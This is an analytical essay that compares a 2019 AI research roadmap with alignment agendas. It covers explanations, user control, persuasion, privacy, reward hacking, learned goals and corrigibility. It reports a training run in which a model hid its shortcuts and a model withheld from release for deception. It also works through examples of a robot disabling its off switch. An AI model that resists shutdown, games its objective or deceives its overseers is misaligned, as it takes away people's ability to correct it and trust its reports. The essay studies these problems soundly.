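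Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result also counts against training models towards the roadmap's trust milestone, because rewarding a model for explanations that increase trust would give it a similar incentive to leave out whatever worries people.

### Correction by users

Most of the roadmap's examples of user control are everyday ones, such as listeners steering a music service with likes and dislikes, or email users moving messages that the software has sorted wrongly. These corrections work because the mistakes are minor and easy to see. The participants doubted that the same tools would suit high-risk decisions. A confidence interval may help an expert reading a chart, but not someone who is talking to an assistant or short of time. They also warned people to stay vigilant, since a system may behave differently after an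 update.

Current chatbots meet the five-year milestone for user control in a limited sense, because users can tell them an answer is wrong and ask for another. But Susan would have to notice a mistake in a legal summary before she could correct it, and she needed the summary because the law was too hard to read. The milestone also assumes that a system will accept correction.

By 2029, systems should also convey their uncertainty, and their wording matters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers containing expressions of certainty about 65% of the time. The researchers multiplied reliance rates like this one by how often each model was confident and wrong, to estimate how often a person would rely on a confident wrong answer. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested, and 40% for the much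 smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Warnings have not reliably helped people judge when to follow AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected good advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after poor decisions about whether to rely on the AI.

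If users often miss errors, someone else has to answer for the consequences. The participants wrote that accountability "resides with the developers", and they wanted rules requiring review boards to oversee research. Gil told Dawson that she worried first about the people who deploy and operate the systems.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The roadmap calls for AI systems to protect people from manipulation, but also to become persuasive. To support teamwork, the participants asked for arguments tailored to each user and based on shared personal experience, with a first milestone in 2024. Other goals would make such persuasion more effective. By 2029, a system should be able to predict people's emotions after observing them for as little as 30 seconds. The roadmap also describes a hypothetical assistant for online discussions that finds the best message and timing to convince people to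 follow its suggestions.

The participants discussed the conflict using the example of a robot health coach. They welcomed a robot that helps people change their habits, but not one whose operator uses its influence to sell them expensive meal plans they don't need. The robot may use the same techniques in both cases, so the difference is whose interests it serves. The participants asked "how would one really know?" and called for methods to monitor and verify persuasive systems. Their goal for 2040 was for users to control their systems' use of persuasion and to get warnings when others try to manipulate them.

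That principle is sensible, but the five-year milestone is a weak start because it covers only systems that persuade "knowingly". A company could train a coach to increase sales, and the coach could learn whatever phrasing sells without representing persuasion as a goal. The participants also observed that people are more easily influenced by those they trust. Progress on the trust milestone could therefore make manipulation easier.

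The experiments on explanations are also evidence about persuasion. For the LSAT questions, one of Bansal's co-authors wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI recommended a wrong option, people who saw the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 with text from real chatbots. Neither team tailored its explanations to individual participants, so a plausible reason can mislead people even without the personal tailoring that the roadmap asked for. These experiments do not show how much tailoring would add to the effect.

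Developers have begun to test models for this ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses "harmful manipulation" as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and includes independent testing. Such tests can measure what a model is capable of, but not how a particular company will use it. In the roadmap's example, the harm comes from a business selling an ordinary product to its own customers.

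### Privacy

An assistant that uses a microphone and a camera collects data about its user, the user's home and anyone nearby. The participants' main remedy was data minimisation, in which a system collects and shares only the data it needs and does not keep or reuse it without permission. For instance, a system that recognises pointing needs video of a person's hands, but it can discard the video immediately.

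With local processing, a camera or web browser could remove bystanders' faces and send on only the result, so the application never receives the original video. For cloud systems, the participants wanted developers to separate identifying details from the rest of the data.

The roadmap also criticizes the fact that people who refuse data collection often lose the service altogether. Consent means little when refusing means going without a useful product. The roadmap calls for letting users choose what they share, and when, and still have a working system. Developers would have to build systems that cope with missing data, which the roadmap also recommends for people who cannot speak clearly or use a camera.

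Differential privacy, one of the roadmap's options for 2034, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the results would not depend on anyone's data at all.

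For example, a tenants' group could survey tenants about whether they have ever withheld rent. Each tenant flips a coin in private and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, the tenant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tenant who has withheld rent answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while one who has not does so with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no" answers, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A landlord who sees a "yes" can triple the odds they assign to that tenant having withheld rent, but cannot be sure.

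The group can still estimate the total. If a share p of tenants have withheld rent, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 400 of 1,000 tenants answer "yes", the estimate for p is 2 × 0.40 − 0.5 = 0.30, or 30%. This estimate is less precise, so the group needs between four and five times as many tenants as it would with honest answers. Privacy also weakens when tenants answer repeatedly. If a tenant answers five times with new coin flips, the ratio can reach 3⁵ = 243, which is a problem for an assistant that collects data all day.

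Differential privacy is useful when a company wants to learn from many users' data without exposing any of them. It would not help Susan's assistant advise her, because the assistant has to know about her eviction. To keep the eviction private, the assistant would need to process her data locally or on computers that the company cannot look into. The roadmap lists these methods as alternatives, but a good assistant would probably need several of them.

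Current assistants only partly meet the five-year privacy milestones. Phones ask permission before an app uses the microphone or camera, and companies publish notices about what they collect. These measures cover half of the milestone on explaining data collection. The other half is explaining which data a service needs. This is much harder for a user to check, because a notice can list a use for the data without showing that the service needs it.

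The milestone on voice and vision includes preserving privacy but has no test for it. Phones can process some speech and images locally, but the most capable assistants generally run in the cloud, and their users usually have to trust the company's promises about what it keeps and reuses. Some products may meet the participants' standard of minimal sharing and no reuse without permission, but users have little means of checking.

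## How the roadmap compares with the AI safety and alignment agendas of its time

Explanations, user control and privacy protections help people manage an AI system that already has a task. In the same years, AI alignment researchers were studying how to make a system pursue what people intend or value, and what happens when a capable system pursues something else and people try to stop it.

Gil and Selman treat AI safety as a form of systems engineering, concerned with reliability, resilience, monitoring and control. They discuss alignment mainly in a short passage, "Alignment with Human Values and Social Norms". Its examples are about social understanding. A system should know that it may borrow someone's pen but not their coffee mug, and that an employer who asks "what are you doing?" needs a different answer than a co-worker does. The participants thought systems had to share human values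 to behave ethically, and they expected policies and regulation to help ensure ethical behavior.

Alignment may have received little space because the participants expected AI to remain "far from having general intelligent capabilities" even after 20 years. These are the targets that bear on it most:

| | 5 years (2024) | 10 years (2029) | 15 years (2034) | Stretch goal (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
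| Human values | Systems consider ethical requirements when deciding how to pursue their goals | Systems reason well about conflicting norms | Systems reason broadly about the ethics of their own and others' actions | Systems act to prevent unethical behaviour by people and other AI systems |
| Social cognition | Systems consider social norms | Systems handle conflicting norms and goals | When other people's goals interfere with a task, systems change the task or negotiate | Systems behave appropriately in social situations |
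| Self-maintenance | Users' interactions with a system provide at least 20% of its maintenance | At least 80%, with autonomous updates | Systems need no routine inspections | Systems maintain themselves for years with little or no help from designers |

Under the 2024 milestone on human values, a system's goals are given, and it only has to consider ethics in pursuing them. The next two milestones are about reasoning, so a system could meet them by answering ethical questions well. Current chatbots can discuss conflicting norms at length, but this is weak evidence of how they will act when carrying out a task.

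### The alignment agendas

Some of the roadmap's organisers had followed this research for years. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. One of its subgroups doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) quote that subgroup in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and thank Selman, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes for feedback. Dietterich and Parkes later helped to organise the roadmap.

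According to Russell and his co-authors, a proof about an AI design can guarantee that the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. The guarantee fails if φ is false in the real world. If ψ is wrong, the system can meet its specification and still do harm. Most of the roadmap's research on trust concerns φ, such as whether the training data are representative. The alignment agendas focus much more on ψ, and on whether a trained system pursues ψ at all.

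The US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) also covers long-term safety and value alignment. It anticipates systems that modify their own software, and recommends research on checking them against their designers' original goals and on confining them during evaluation. Gil and Selman say the roadmap is consistent with this plan and adds detail. However, the roadmap adds no detail on confinement, even though its self-maintenance targets include systems that update themselves by 2029.

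In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought the subject closer to ordinary machine learning. They studied accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They used an office cleaning robot as their example because they thought talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions".

Two more papers came out while the roadmap was in progress. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* appeared in November 2018, the month of the first workshop. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* appeared in June 2019, after the full draft of the roadmap had gone out for comment, so the participants could hardly have built on it.

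### Data shift and wrong objectives

The agendas agree most about data shift, which the roadmap treats more thoroughly than the alignment papers do, with competence models, provenance records and dated targets. Amodei and colleagues worried especially about systems that act directly on the world. A cleaning strategy that a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot may carry it out before anyone sees the mistake. The roadmap covers this in a vignette in which a system that plans a city's evacuation detects conditions it cannot handle and hands control to people.

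The agendas differ much more on wrong objectives. Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it, a robot that cleans once collects 100 grams. A robot that then empties its container onto the floor and cleans again, ten times over, collects 1,100 grams and leaves the floor no cleaner. The designers could reward the robot for a clean floor instead, but it would still have to measure cleanliness somehow. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, which they call reward hacking.

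The vacuum cleaner's data may be accurate, and its competence model could correctly predict that it will collect 1,100 grams. The roadmap warns that designers may formulate a problem wrongly, but its examples are mostly statistical, such as overlooking a trend. Its research chapters discuss people who game AI systems, such as sellers who manipulate recommendations, but not AI systems that game their own objectives. This is a serious gap because reward hacking was a practical engineering problem by 2026, as Google found in the training run where a model took more shortcuts and mentioned fewer of them.

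The roadmap does include part of a remedy for reward hacking, although the participants did not make that connection. In a passage on markets, they wanted systems to learn individual preferences by 2024, mainly so that AI could help share out scarce resources such as road space. A driver who is in no hurry, for example, may accept a slower route. Russell and colleagues suggest a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do.

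### Oversight and learned goals

Teaching a system what people want takes a lot of human judgement. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but its designers cannot decide what it should do with every object. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight.

One response is reward modeling, in which people judge samples of a system's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains on those predictions. This works only if people can tell good results from bad ones. When results are hard to judge, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training AI assistants to help. A person assessing a novel written by AI, for example, could use assistants that summarise the plot and check the prose. But people have to oversee the assistants too, and an assistant's mistakes can affect every system it helps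 to judge.

The roadmap's approach to oversight relies heavily on explanations that an untrained person can understand. Such explanations are less useful when the system knows much more than the person, because people often accept plausible reasons for wrong answers. The participants also wrote that complex systems would need "human judgment and oversight" throughout their lifetimes for the foreseeable future, which conflicts with the roadmap's self-maintenance targets, which would end routine inspections by 2034.

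A system trained on the right objective may still learn to pursue a different one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and calls the trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for ways to reach a goal. An image classifier generally is not a mesa-optimizer, since it only sorts pictures. Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's goal match the one its designers trained it for.

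Suppose designers train the cleaning robot in offices where everything on the floor is rubbish. "Remove the rubbish" and "empty the floor" then produce the same behaviour and earn the same training score. In a nursery, a robot that had learned to empty the floor would throw away the toys. This robot is still competent but has the wrong goal, whereas data shift usually makes a system less competent. A competence model that checked only whether the robot could achieve its goal would not detect the problem.

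The roadmap's research chapters do not discuss learned goals, though the participants wanted designers to check what a system has learned, which could in principle include its goals. The argument about mesa-optimizers was also largely theoretical in 2019, so this omission is easier to excuse than the one on reward hacking.

### Resistance to correction

Russell and colleagues argue that a system may resist being switched off simply because it could not then finish its task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a job, and people switch it off early one time in five. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 points if it disables the switch. A robot that only maximises points will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear or wish to survive. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction.

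One approach is to make the robot unsure of its objective. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the job is worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it disables the switch and carries on, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and people stop it exactly when the job is harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot has a reason to let people stop it.

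This depends on people's judgement. If they stopped half of the good jobs and none of the harmful ones, the value of leaving the switch alone would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, and the robot would do better to disable it. The incentive to leave the switch alone also disappears once the robot is certain that the job is good.

Safety measures can themselves make an AI system resist people. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, so that it does not knock over vases. A simple version of this penalty would also lead the robot to stop people from changing anything.

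The roadmap's 2024 milestone on user control is that users can correct undesirable behaviour, but no target covers systems that resist correction. Its 2034 milestone on social cognition could make correction harder, because it would allow a system to negotiate with people whose goals interfere with its task, including someone who wants to switch it off. Such negotiation is reasonable between colleagues planning a project, but not in an emergency. In the evacuation vignette, people take back control of a system from a foreign attacker, not from the system itself.

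### Should AI prevent unethical behaviour?

The roadmap's 2040 goal is that AI systems "will act to prevent others" from behaving unethically, while the surrounding text mentions only encouraging people to behave ethically. The participants did not define "prevent", which could mean anything from refusing to help a user to locking them out. They also wanted systems to hold "thoughtful conversations" when the ethics are complicated.

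An assistant can usually refuse a request without undermining user control. If Susan, the tenant in the eviction vignette, asked her assistant to forge a rent receipt, it could decline and she would still control it. Stronger forms of prevention conflict with the requirement that the assistant act entirely on her behalf, and with users' ability to correct it. If a system mistakenly judged a correction to be unethical, the goal of preventing unethical behavior would require it to block the correction just when the user most needed to make it. The roadmap could avoid this conflict by allowing systems to refuse tasks but never to resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for them.

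It is also unclear whose ethics the system should apply. Russell and colleagues note that even a complete body of law would be a poor specification, because legislators rely on people to interpret it case by case. The roadmap addresses disagreement between people through research on conflicting norms and on online communities that define civility differently. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that an earlier agenda on aligning superintelligence, by contrast, did not directly address systems that serve several stakeholders. But letting a system enforce its own view of ethics becomes riskier as people disagree more about ethics.

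### People, deployment and the system's own aims

There is a strong case for Gil's view that the people who deploy AI are the first concern. In 2019, AI systems already affected decisions about credit, policing and jobs, and better training, standards and laws could reduce the harm without a scientific breakthrough. The danger of a system pursuing its own aims was much more speculative.

The later experiments on explanations support this view. Kim and colleagues found that people relied more on wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, and a system can mislead people in this way without having aims of its own. Whoever deploys the system decides whether people who cannot check its answers will depend on it.

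One argument for treating a system's aims as a separate danger is that a careful, well-meaning developer can still produce a model that deceives people. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This does not prove that the model had goals of its own, since its training may have rewarded deception by accident. But the problem was in the model, so training users better would not have fixed it.

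The two dangers also overlap. If developers train a chatbot on users' approval, it may learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are right, so a wrong objective is partly to blame if users then trust it too much. People found the shortcuts at Google by checking the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. The participants had good reason to put deployment first in 2019, but less reason to set so few research targets for the other danger, because operators cannot manage a fault that nobody knows how to detect.

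### The forecast on general intelligence

The participants forecast that AI would still be far from general intelligence after 20 years. This fits poorly with their own goals for 2040, which included systems with "human-like" thinking in complex social environments and machine learning that discovers causal models worthy of a scientific journal.

Progress has since been faster than Gil expected. She told the Brookings audience in April 2026 that the plateau she had foreseen had not come. The forecast runs to 2039, so it could still prove correct, but it is now a less reliable basis for planning.

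The forecast was a weak reason to neglect alignment even in 2019. Russell and colleagues compare this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They also note that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The vacuum cleaner example also shows that reward hacking does not require general intelligence.

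### The AAAI panel of 2025

In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a presidential panel that included Gil, Selman, Dietterich and Russell (AAAI, 2025). The findings are the panel's, so they do not show what Gil thinks on each point. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, writes in the introduction that ethics and safety have become central themes at all major AI conferences, and she hopes that technological progress will be "aligned to human values".

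The report has one chapter on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence, which the roadmap mostly set aside. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, contributed to the chapter on general intelligence. The introduction describes a shift from properties that engineers design and validate to behaviours that emerge in training. This shift makes it harder to treat safety purely as systems engineering, which usually starts from a specification.

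The panel's definition of trustworthiness includes robustness, understandability and respect for human values. The panel calls factuality and trustworthiness together the largest topic in AI research, and reports that most scientists are pessimistic about solving these problems soon. Developers now train models on feedback from thousands of people, much as the reward-modeling researchers proposed in 2018. According to AAAI, the cost of employing so many people has become a major bottleneck, and researchers are looking for ways to reduce the need for human feedback. Amodei and colleagues described the same problem in 2016, using the example of a robot that could not ask about every object on the floor.
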